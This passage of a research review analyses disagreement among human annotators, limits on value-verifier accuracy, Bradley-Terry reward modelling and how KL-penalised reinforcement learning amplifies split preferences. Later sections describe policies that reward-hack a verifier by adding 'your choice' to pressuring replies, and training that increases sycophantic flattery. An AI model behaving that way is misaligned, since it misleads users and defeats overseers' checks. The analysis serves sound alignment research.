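where $p_i(y)$ is the share of people who would choose label $y$. Inoshita averaged this over the texts and divided it by a classifier's actual error, which gives the fraction of the classifier's mistakes that no classifier could avoid.

Inoshita estimated the shares in several ways. One used the raw label counts, which overstate agreement. Another corrected strongly for the small number of annotators, and a third used patterns across the whole dataset to supply information missing from three labels. Inoshita also tried removing estimated annotator mistakes. To avoid circular reasoning, Inoshita used labels from some of each text's annotators for the estimate and labels from the others for scoring.

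With the emotions grouped into seven categories, the estimated unavoidable error was 26% using the raw counts and 39% using the strong correction. The classifier's actual error was about 39%, so it could have a lot of room for improvement or none, depending on the method. Across all the methods, the estimated unavoidable fraction of its error ranged from 0.38 to 1.03. A fraction above 1 is impossible if the estimate is right, and Inoshita treats it as a warning of a faulty estimate or leaked test data, not as a sign of superhuman ability.

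At least about 33% of this classifier's error on GoEmotions is unavoidable, and this was the only claim that passed every check. A larger model had almost the same error, so size alone didn't help. The most cautious estimates of the unavoidable share were similar for two yes-or-no tasks, at 41% of a classifier's error for offensiveness and 36% for irony.

Most of the value datasets also have few annotators per text, so a claim that a verifier has "reached the human limit" on them would depend heavily on how that limit was estimated. Even a well-estimated limit applies only to the annotators, labels and information used in the study. For example, showing annotators and the verifier the message a post replied to could reduce disagreement and raise the limit.

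### Ceilings for ratings on a scale

When people rate how strongly a text expresses a value, researchers often use correlations instead of percentages. The reliability $R$ of a set of ratings is the correlation we would expect with a second set collected in the same way. Unreliable ratings weaken every correlation with them, by an amount that a standard formula gives:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{verifier}}\,R_{\text{ratings}}}$$

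A perfect predictor of the shared reading has $r_{\text{true}}=1$ and no random error of its own, so its correlation with the ratings can't exceed $\sqrt{R_{\text{ratings}}}$. If one rater's reliability is 0.20, the ceiling is 0.45. Averaging more raters raises it, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $n$ raters:

$$R_n = \frac{nR_1}{1+(n-1)R_1}$$

| Raters in the average | Reliability | Correlation with a perfect predictor | Correlation with one more rater |
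|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

The formulas assume that the raters are a random sample of the relevant population, that each rating is the shared reading plus independent error of about the same size, and that the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the raters' errors. "Error" here includes lasting personal readings as well as slips, so a verifier that models a rater's leanings can exceed 0.45. A habit that all the raters share counts as part of the shared reading, which makes the ratings look like a more reliable guide to the population than they are.

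The 0.201 correlation between raters that Epstein and colleagues found doesn't suit these formulas, because it compares how two people order 19 values within one post, while the formulas need ratings of one value across many posts. If two people see caring almost everywhere and tradition almost nowhere, their orders will tend to match within each post, even if they disagree about which posts express the most caring. Using 0.201 with six raters per post, the formulas also predict a correlation of about 0.33 between one person and the average of the other five, but Epstein and colleagues found 0.260. Their rounding of the averages may account for some of the gap.

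### Models that score above people

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that programs can sort or compare them. Across 16 datasets, people averaged 77.6% and the best model 80.1%. The gap was much wider for emotions in English texts, where people matched the dataset's labels only 45.8% of the time and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.39. The paper gives the best model's score on this task as 87.1%, but its results table lists the same number as that model's average over four English classification tasks.

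A reader could label one of the texts, a complaint about having to laugh at customers' stupid jokes, as sadness, anger or surprise. El Assadi and colleagues suspect that the models scored well by reproducing patterns in the dataset's labels, not by understanding emotions better. The people had no access to those labels and little guidance on how the original annotators had chosen between emotions.

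Models also scored higher than people on some tasks where people agreed well, such as ordering English documents by relevance (96.4 against 87.2), so low agreement isn't the only explanation for a model's lead. The human scores are imprecise, since each task had only 20 to 50 items and one or two annotators.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The models it tested outscored people on items with uncertain labels but were quite weak compared with people on items with clear labels. When labels are uncertain, a test can hardly distinguish a good reader from a poor one. If 95% of people would give the shared reading, a perfect reader scores 95% against one person's label, and someone who is right 70% of the time scores 68%. If only 60% would give it, the scores are 60% and 54%, a gap that could easily be due to chance on a test of 100 items.

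*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with the raters that Epstein and colleagues had recruited, on about 4,500 of the same posts. On the 0-to-6 scale, GPT-4o was on average 0.95 points away from the mean human rating, while individual raters were 1.07 points away from the mean of the other raters. GPT-4o did at least as well as people on all but three of the 19 values.

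The comparison slightly favours GPT-4o, because its target averaged the ratings of one more person than each rater's target did. That effect is too small to explain the gap. But even a program that ignored the posts could beat an individual rater. If one rater's reliability for a value is 0.20 and each post has six raters, a program that always gave the value's average rating would have only about a third of a typical rater's squared error, because its ratings would not include the error that comes from one person's reading of a post.

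GPT-4o also seems to be far from the highest possible accuracy. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report a second measure of error that gives more weight to large misses. GPT-4o scored 1.45 on it, and individual raters scored 1.74. If raters vary independently around the population's average, a perfect predictor would score roughly 0.65. Epstein and colleagues had found that untrained GPT-4o agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, as measured by rank correlation. So the same model can look better or worse than a person on much the same posts, depending on the measure.

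### Better reading or better imitation?

A model can score highly by learning the habits of the people who labelled the data. In *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024), one team of raters had labelled brain recordings as normal or abnormal, and models matched those labels more closely than separate experts usually match each other. According to the paper, a model can learn to replicate one team's judgement, so the usual level of agreement between experts doesn't limit its score.

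The same could happen with a value verifier. Suppose one team labels all the data, and its reading differs systematically from the population's on 20% of texts. A verifier that learned the team's reading perfectly would score 100% on the team's labels but get the population's reading wrong on 20% of texts.

Such cases also limit a more optimistic result. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that a model's accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on its accuracy against the unobserved true label. If annotators slip at random, a verifier that gives the shared reading 90% of the time would score only 82% against a majority of three, so the test understates its accuracy. But the result depends on the verifier's mistakes being unrelated to the annotators'. A verifier that has learned their shared mistakes would score above its true accuracy.

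Researchers can test whether a verifier has learned how a population reads texts or only one labeling team's habits by having new people from the population it will serve label the same test texts. A verifier that learned the team's habits should be less accurate against the new labels, while one that learned the population's reading should score about as well as before, and better as more people join the panel.

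Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also tested GPT-4o's scores in a different way, with new people. They showed 141 users of X two versions of their own feeds, one in the platform's usual order and one ranked by GPT-4o's scores for a value, and asked which version reflected that value more. Participants chose the ranked feed 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4o's scores must reflect something that people outside the original panel also see. But each ranked feed contained only the 20 highest-scoring posts out of about 270, so the test shows little about borderline posts. Results also varied by value, from 100% for preserving nature to 47% for avoiding upsetting others.

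Lasting disagreement among users limits how accurate a verifier can be if it must give everyone the same answer, and more labels can't remove that limit. Random labelling mistakes mainly make the verifier's accuracy harder to measure, and a larger panel reduces their effect. If the goal is to predict how a population reads a text, the verifier can also fail because the people who labelled its data don't represent that population, and a test that uses the same people's labels won't reveal the problem.

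When a verifier judges compliance with a written rule, the developer can settle a lasting disagreement by deciding what the rule means. If the ruling is clear enough, a verifier could in principle match it every time. Its measured accuracy would rise, but users who read the rule differently would still think the verifier was wrong.

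## What does a reward model do with split labels, and what does optimisation do next?

Developers usually train a reward model on preference labels. Each label records which of two answers to a prompt someone preferred. Two people choose the same answer roughly 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. The reward model has to turn these divided votes into one score for each answer, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more common. Even if the scores reflect the votes perfectly, reinforcement learning can turn a 60/40 split among annotators into a policy that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time.

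### How often people prefer the same answer

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired workers on 38% of choices about sentiment and 46% of choices about summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers comparing two summaries agreed 72% of the time, a kappa of about 0.44 if each summary is equally likely to win. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers who had passed a screening test agreed 72.6% of the time, and a second group who hadn't taken it agreed 77.3%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its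 crowdworkers.

The researchers who studied summaries agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest pairs and 65% of the hardest, in which both summaries came from the same trained policy. Discussing the pairs raised agreement to about 95%. The hardest pairs matter most here, because during reinforcement learning the reward model mainly compares outputs of a single policy.

More recent figures are no higher, though the tasks differ too much to show a trend. For *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation, spending over an hour on each comparison, and agreed 71% of the time. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters of dialogues about dementia care reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.52. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118.

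Asking narrower questions can increase agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of pairs when they gave one overall preference, but on 69.00% when they judged only helpfulness and 66.53% when they judged only safety.

Some published agreement coefficients are much higher because the researchers removed disagreement before calculating them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people compare each pair of answers on a six-step scale. Cohen's kappa, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.489 on the raw labels. The team then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three were still far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered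 outlying labels and contested pairs in the same way and report 0.890 for 40,476 pairs.

Keeping the three most similar labels creates agreement by itself. If five people flipped coins to choose between two answers, at least three would always match, so those three would agree 100% of the time. The effect is weaker on a six-step scale, and it disappears when a pair has only three labels. But a kappa of 0.89 after this procedure is weak evidence of how often two people would agree on an ordinary pair. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also warns that a reward model trained only on comparisons with high agreement may learn superficial differences.

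Agreement also depends on which answers people compare. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among replies selected to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models each wrote four replies to the same prompts, the four included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. People who compare replies like these have few chances to show that they disagree about tradition, so a reward model trained on their choices gets little evidence of that disagreement.

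### From votes to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score $r$ and predicts how often people will prefer $A$ to $B$ from the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If 60% of people prefer $A$, the best-fitting reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or 0.405. A 75/25 split gives 1.10, and an even split gives 0. A verifier trained on yes-or-no compliance labels can work the same way. If 60% of annotators think an answer complies, the answer's log-odds of complying are also 0.405.

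Developers often replace the votes with the majority label, which widens the gap. If the training data recorded only that $A$ won, no finite gap would be large enough to fit it. In practice, the reward model also has to fit many similar pairs, some of which went the other way. Suppose 60% of people prefer the answer like $A$ in each of these pairs, and a new panel of five labels each pair. That answer wins the majority on 68% of the panels, so the fitted gap is 0.766, nearly twice the gap that fits a 60% vote share. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that real reward models also produced smaller gaps when trained on vote shares than on majority labels.

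A small gap between two answers' Bradley-Terry scores is ambiguous even when it is accurate. The scores look the same whether everyone is nearly indifferent between the answers or 60% strongly prefer one and 40% strongly prefer the other.

### How reward models score contested pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets, which had been public only in combined form. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, the figure was 24%. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

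The researchers read samples of the contested pairs to find out why people had disagreed. They could record more than one cause for each pair. The most common was a difference in length, which they found in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Other common causes were formatting (20% and 32%), prompts that allowed more than one interpretation (20% and 22%) and errors in an answer (14% and 24%). In MultiPref, 20% of the contested pairs contrasted two ways of refusing a request.

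Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their evidence makes that plausible but can't establish it, because the annotators didn't compare the same answers a second time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people did repeat their comparisons. They preferred the same answer in 73.9% of the cases where they had originally found it much better, but in only 58.6% of those where they had found it slightly better.

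A reward model that represented the votes well would score the two answers in a pair closer together when annotators disagreed about which was better. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained hardly did this. One that predicted HelpSteer2 scores put the answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. The average gap was 0.86 points when most annotators called the pair a tie.

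The researchers also tested whether a small gap could identify strongly contested pairs. Bradley-Terry models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, where guessing would score 0.5. Training on every individual label instead of the majority didn't help (0.44 and 0.49). It made the model less confident in general, including about pairs on which people agreed.

The Bradley-Terry formula allows a small gap between the two rewards for a contested pair, but the reward model still has to predict from the text that people will disagree, which may be hard to learn from only a few labels per pair. Models used as judges had a similar weakness. On MultiPref, one picked a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed.

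### Pooling people who use different criteria

A reward model's training data usually doesn't include who supplied each label or what they were looking for. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count if every pair is equally likely to be compared. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

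In the earlier example, a user asks whether to turn down a job abroad to look after their father. One reply firmly recommends turning it down, another gently suggests doing so, and a third gives no advice. Suppose 60% of annotators want clear advice and rank the replies firm, gentle, none. The other 40% dislike pressure and rank them gentle, none, firm.

| Reply | Preferred to firm | Preferred to gentle | Preferred to none | Borda count |
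|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| None | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The gentle reply gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer the firm reply to it. The fitted scores imply that only 42% do. Without the third reply, the firm one would win, so the ranking of two answers can depend on what else the annotators compared. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda counting can fail to choose an option that beats every other head to head, as the firm reply does here. It also notes that a language model's answers, unlike the fixed list of candidates in an election, change as developers collect more data.

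The gentle reply may be a reasonable compromise. Pooling looks worse in an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favour answers that omit the grants. Those answers are slightly more convenient for the majority but much worse for the students who need the money. A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them, and the researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

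Hidden influences do less harm when they are random than when they favour particular kinds of answer, as a student's income does. The same paper proves that the ranking matches the average benefit if the influences add independent random amounts, with the same distribution, to the value of every answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, it predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the chance that people prefer $A$ to $B$ is

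$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They call this distributional preference learning and tested it on Anthropic's data, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers combined the two sets without telling the model which was which. The share of variation that the model could attribute to the answers themselves was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the combined set. It had therefore detected that something was missing.

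They then tested whether reward models preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that predicted probabilities for a fixed set of scores did so 32.1% of the time when they ranked answers by average score. When they instead ranked each answer by a low score that the model predicted it would almost certainly exceed, the rate fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2%. The improvement came from this cautious rule, which favours answers that few people would strongly dislike. The rule suits safety better than it suits topics such as political opinion, where it would favour bland answers.

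The predicted ranges are also hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine how large the disagreement is. Pairwise comparisons also can't always show which groups of annotators exist. If every pair among three answers splits evenly, half the annotators may rank them in one order and half in the reverse, or all six orders may be equally common. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers. Predicted ranges still carry some information. Zhang and colleagues developed a version that scored 0.62 at picking out strongly contested pairs in MultiPref, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary model, and predicted which answer people preferred just as accurately.

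### How optimisation sharpens a split

Developers usually add a penalty to reinforcement learning to keep the policy near the model it started from. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, $\pi_0$. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

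where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same solution, but its $\beta$ is the inverse of the penalty weight, so a larger $\beta$ there means stronger optimisation.

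Suppose only two answers are possible, and 60% of people prefer $A$. The table shows how often the best policy gives $A$. In the first two columns of results, the starting model gives both answers equally often. In the last column, it gives $A$ 20% of the time.

| Penalty weight | Reward from vote shares | Reward from majorities of five | Vote shares, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 68% | 27% |
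| 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.95% | 94% |

With a weight of 1 and an even start, the policy reproduces the annotators' 60/40 split. With a weight of 0.1, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. The weight matters only relative to the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the weight.

This calculation doesn't assume a faulty reward model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case, in which one side's answer disappears, "preference collapse", and shows that it can happen even when the reward represents human preferences perfectly. The penalty also pulls the policy towards the starting model's leanings. In the last column, a policy trained with a weight of 1 gives the majority's answer only 27% of the time.

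Sharpening can be reasonable when the developer knows nothing about individual users. A policy that copies the 60/40 split gives a random user the answer they prefer 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), and always giving $A$ raises this to 60%. But the people who prefer $B$ then never get their answer, whereas copying the split gives it to them 40% of the time.

### When the labelled majority is wrong

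The labels may also favour an answer that most people don't prefer. If 45% of a population prefers an answer and five people chosen at random vote on it, the answer wins a majority about 41% of the time:

$$10(0.45^3)(0.55^2)+5(0.45^4)(0.55)+0.45^5 = 0.407$$

The effect on training depends on whether the panel changes. If a new panel judges each pair, 59% of the labels on similar pairs favour the answer most of the population prefers, and with many such pairs the reward model can still learn that preference. If the same five people label the whole dataset, and each consistently prefers either firm advice or no advice, there is a 41% chance that almost every relevant label favours the less popular kind of answer. Collecting more pairs from the same five people won't correct this. Even a panel of 101 people chosen at random would have about a 16% chance of favouring the less popular kind of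 answer.

With a low penalty weight, that accident can lead the policy to give almost everyone an answer that only 45% of people prefer.

### Why a consistent quirk matters more than random error

Reward models score many features at once, so a quirk will usually be a small part of the score. Suppose an answer's reward is its true value plus 0.3 times an unrelated style feature, such as how formal it sounds:

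$$r = v + 0.3s$$

If $v$ and $s$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, style accounts for $0.09/1.09$, or 8%, of the variance in the reward. A check of the reward model's accuracy would hardly notice it. Now let the policy write $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest reward, a simple form of optimisation called best-of-$n$. The expected changes, in standard deviations, are:

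| Answers to choose from | True value | Style |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.47 | +0.44 |
| 1,000 | +3.10 | +0.93 |

An answer 0.93 standard deviations above average is more formal than about 82% of what the policy wrote before selection. True value also rises, in a fixed ratio to the change in style. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives the same ratio in this model, raising value by $1/\beta$ and style by $0.3/\beta$. Users therefore get much better answers, though the answers are also more formal.

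Random error of the same size wouldn't make the chosen answers more formal, because it wouldn't depend on anything in the text. If the reward were $v$ plus 0.3 times a random number redrawn each time the model scored an answer, picking the best of 1,000 would still raise true value by 3.10, compared with 3.24 if the reward had no error.

The two kinds of labelling error also affect learning algorithms differently, as Reidsma and Carletta showed in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008). They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, then corrupted the labels in 200 ways to produce kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted labels and the correct ones. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, even at very low kappas, and it scored higher against the correct labels than against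 the corrupted ones.

When the simulated annotators overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels had the same bias, so at lower kappas the network's measured accuracy was too high. This happened below a kappa of about 0.55 when the item's features strongly predicted the correct label, but it could happen even above the customary threshold of 0.8 when they predicted it only weakly.

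Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items two annotators disagree on and testing whether one person's label helps predict the other's. If it does, the disagreement contains a pattern that a model could learn. Their test can't work for yes-or-no labels, because when two people disagree, one label always determines the other. A researcher could instead compare how often each annotator said yes when they disagreed, or check whether the disagreements occur mainly in texts with a particular feature.

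### When the quirk takes over

In the formality example, true value keeps pace with style because it has no upper limit. Suppose instead that the best 10% of answers are all equally good, as might happen with a simple request that many replies fully satisfy. Among 1,000 answers, about 100 would tie for the highest true value, and the most formal of them would win. It would be more than 2.5 standard deviations more formal than average, instead of 0.93. Similarly, when a policy already complies with a value nearly all the time, further training can raise its score mainly through whatever else the verifier rewards.

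Rare, large errors can be worse. Suppose the reward is exactly right except that one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that mistakenly adds 10 points. If we pick the highest-scoring of 10 answers, the phrase will rarely appear, and the chosen answer's true value will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase, and an answer with the phrase will then almost certainly be chosen. The average true value falls to about 1.4, whereas an accurate reward would give 3.2.

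Shapira and colleagues make a related point about any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, such as endorsing a user's false belief. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers show it, training changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers that show the behaviour, $m_0$ is the average over answers that don't, and $\beta$ is again the penalty weight. The behaviour becomes more common whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the starting model almost never shows the behaviour, $p(1-p)$ is tiny, and so is the change unless the reward strongly favours the behaviour.

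Whether training increases or reduces a behaviour can depend on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user and the other half are honest. Every honest answer scores 0.5, while one in 100 flattering answers scores 5 and the rest score 0. Honest answers average 0.5 and flattering ones 0.05, so a developer who compared only averages would expect flattery to fall. With a penalty weight of 10, it does fall, to 49%. With a weight of 1, the rare high-scoring answers become much more common, and flattery rises to 60%.

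### Three outcomes that can look alike

Suppose that after training against a verifier for "respect the user's autonomy", a policy ends almost every reply by telling the user that the choice is theirs. Most people may want this ending, while a minority finds it evasive. The policy would then almost always follow the majority's reading over the minority's. This can happen even if the annotators represent the population well and the verifier has learned their votes correctly.

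Alternatively, the ending may appeal mainly to the few people who labelled the data, in which case their idiosyncratic preference has spread to everyone who uses the policy. Shapira and colleagues suggest this might happen when the same person writes a prompt and judges the replies, because that person may reward replies that share their own misconception. They conjecture that using different people for the two tasks would produce less sycophantic reward models.

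The annotators may also have had no such preference. The verifier may have learned only that the words "your choice" often appear in compliant answers, and the policy may now add them to replies that otherwise pressure the user. Exploiting the verifier's mistakes in this way is often called reward hacking. When Fang and colleagues trained policies against a reward model based on majority labels, quality as scored by a separate model declined rapidly, which they attributed to reward hacking.

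Showing the policy's replies to two groups of people can help to separate these cases:

| What happened | The original annotators | New people from the population |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's reading crowded out the minority's | Mostly approve | Mostly approve, but a consistent minority objects |
| The annotators' idiosyncrasy spread | Approve | Approve much less often |
| The policy exploited the verifier's mistakes | Object | Object |

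*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called relying on the original annotators alone "perilous", because a policy that pleases them may still not do what the developer cares about.

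## Has reinforcement learning been seen to amplify annotators' quirks?

Differences between groups of raters have carried over into models trained on their ratings, and reinforcement learning has spread quirks that researchers planted in a judge. But none of the experiments described here trained verifiers on value labels from different annotators and then optimised a policy against each verifier. Most concern general preferences, factual questions or mathematics, and the two closest to values support different conclusions.

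### Retraining a model on different people's ratings

The direct test is to retrain a model with different annotators and keep everything else the same. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. Its 1,095 participants, in the United States and Germany, each rated five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on scales that included toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

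The researchers then trained seven language models on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings per group, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' new answers. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 4.6 points. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than models trained on men's. Training on everyone's ratings improved emotional awareness by 8.3 points and cut toxicity by 24.2 points. Relative to these overall effects, the choice of raters mattered a lot for emotional awareness and much less for toxicity.

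The raters' differences evidently reached the models, but it's hard to say whether training enlarged them, because the raters were compared by how they scored existing answers and the models by how GPT-4o-mini scored their new ones. The direction of the difference even reversed. Conservatives saw more emotional awareness in the answers, yet models trained on their ratings showed less of it, perhaps because generous raters do less to separate good answers from bad ones.

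The agreement across seven models also makes the result look more certain than it is. All seven learned from the same sets of ratings, so chance differences in who was in each group, or in which answers they rated, would affect all of them alike. People within a group also disagreed considerably, with alphas for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44. Retraining on two random halves of the raters would show how large a gap can arise by chance.

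For the group comparisons, Ali and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They tried reinforcement learning only on ratings pooled from all groups, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which favours answers that score above the average of several answers to the same prompt. GRPO cut toxicity by 2.0 points, compared with 15.9 for DPO on the same data, so the experiment provides little evidence of what reinforcement learning would do with one group's ratings.

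### Has the majority's view crowded out the minority's?

Early evidence came from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar and colleagues, which scored how closely models' answers to survey questions matched those of different groups of Americans. A score of 1 meant the distributions of answers were identical. OpenAI's untuned model davinci was closer to people who hadn't finished high school (0.810) than to people with postgraduate education (0.784). Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, was closer to the postgraduate group (0.703) than to those who hadn't finished high school (0.664).

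Similarity fell at every level of education. We would expect this if tuning had narrowed the model's answers, because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time won't match any group's spread of opinion. The reversal may have a different cause, such as who wrote and rated the training examples. These models had supervised training as well as feedback from people, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

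In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) say that the 2024 paper on "preference collapse", in which one side's answer disappears, did not test its theory on models that generate text. They trained Mistral-7B with DPO on Anthropic's preference data and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The model often used the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. They also note that developers typically set the penalty weight between 0.01 and 0.1, which in theory is low enough for such a collapse.

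The stories are evidence that preference training narrows what a model writes, but no annotators had voted on the doctor's name, so we don't know whether the version that remained was the one most people preferred. Some narrowing may even help, since Slocum and colleagues suggest that favouring the majority can be useful where raters disagree through random error.

None of these studies properly measured crowding out for a contested value. That would require knowing how annotators split on a question and counting how often the trained policy gives each side's answer.

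### Preference training that left values in place

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' values through training by measuring their stances. They wrote 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, based on prompts from people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint, a model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and reported 92% agreement.

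Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and this change was essentially complete after 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the datasets, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

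The researchers then continued training on two popular preference datasets and concluded that this changed the models' values very little, but their figures are less clear-cut. With UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from an AI model, support on climate change rose by 0.20 under proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning against a reward model, and by 0.27 under SimPO, a relative of DPO. Both changes are larger than the 0.15 that Alpaca had added on immigration.

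Bhatia and colleagues suspected that preference datasets usually have little effect because the preferred and rejected answers differ in style more than in stance. So they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supporting and one opposing answer, and marked either all the supporting answers or all the opposing ones as preferred. When the supporting answers were preferred, the probability of a supportive answer on immigration rose by 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO, but did not change with PPO. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition.

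PPO is the only one of the three methods that uses reinforcement learning, and in this experiment a completely one-sided preference had almost no effect under it. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, and they saw larger shifts when they reduced that penalty. The penalty may not fully explain the result, because PPO had raised support on immigration by 0.11 with UltraFeedback, where the stance signal was much weaker.

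This is the best evidence that a preference about values can be present in the labels without reaching the policy. It can't show what happens to a minority view, because the artificial dataset contained no disagreement.

### Flattery and favourite words

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe, was an early example of a habit found in both preference labels and trained models. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues documented it in several production assistants. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Sharma's team also found that people comparing answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. But Shapira and colleagues describe the evidence linking such preferences to more sycophantic models as mostly observational.

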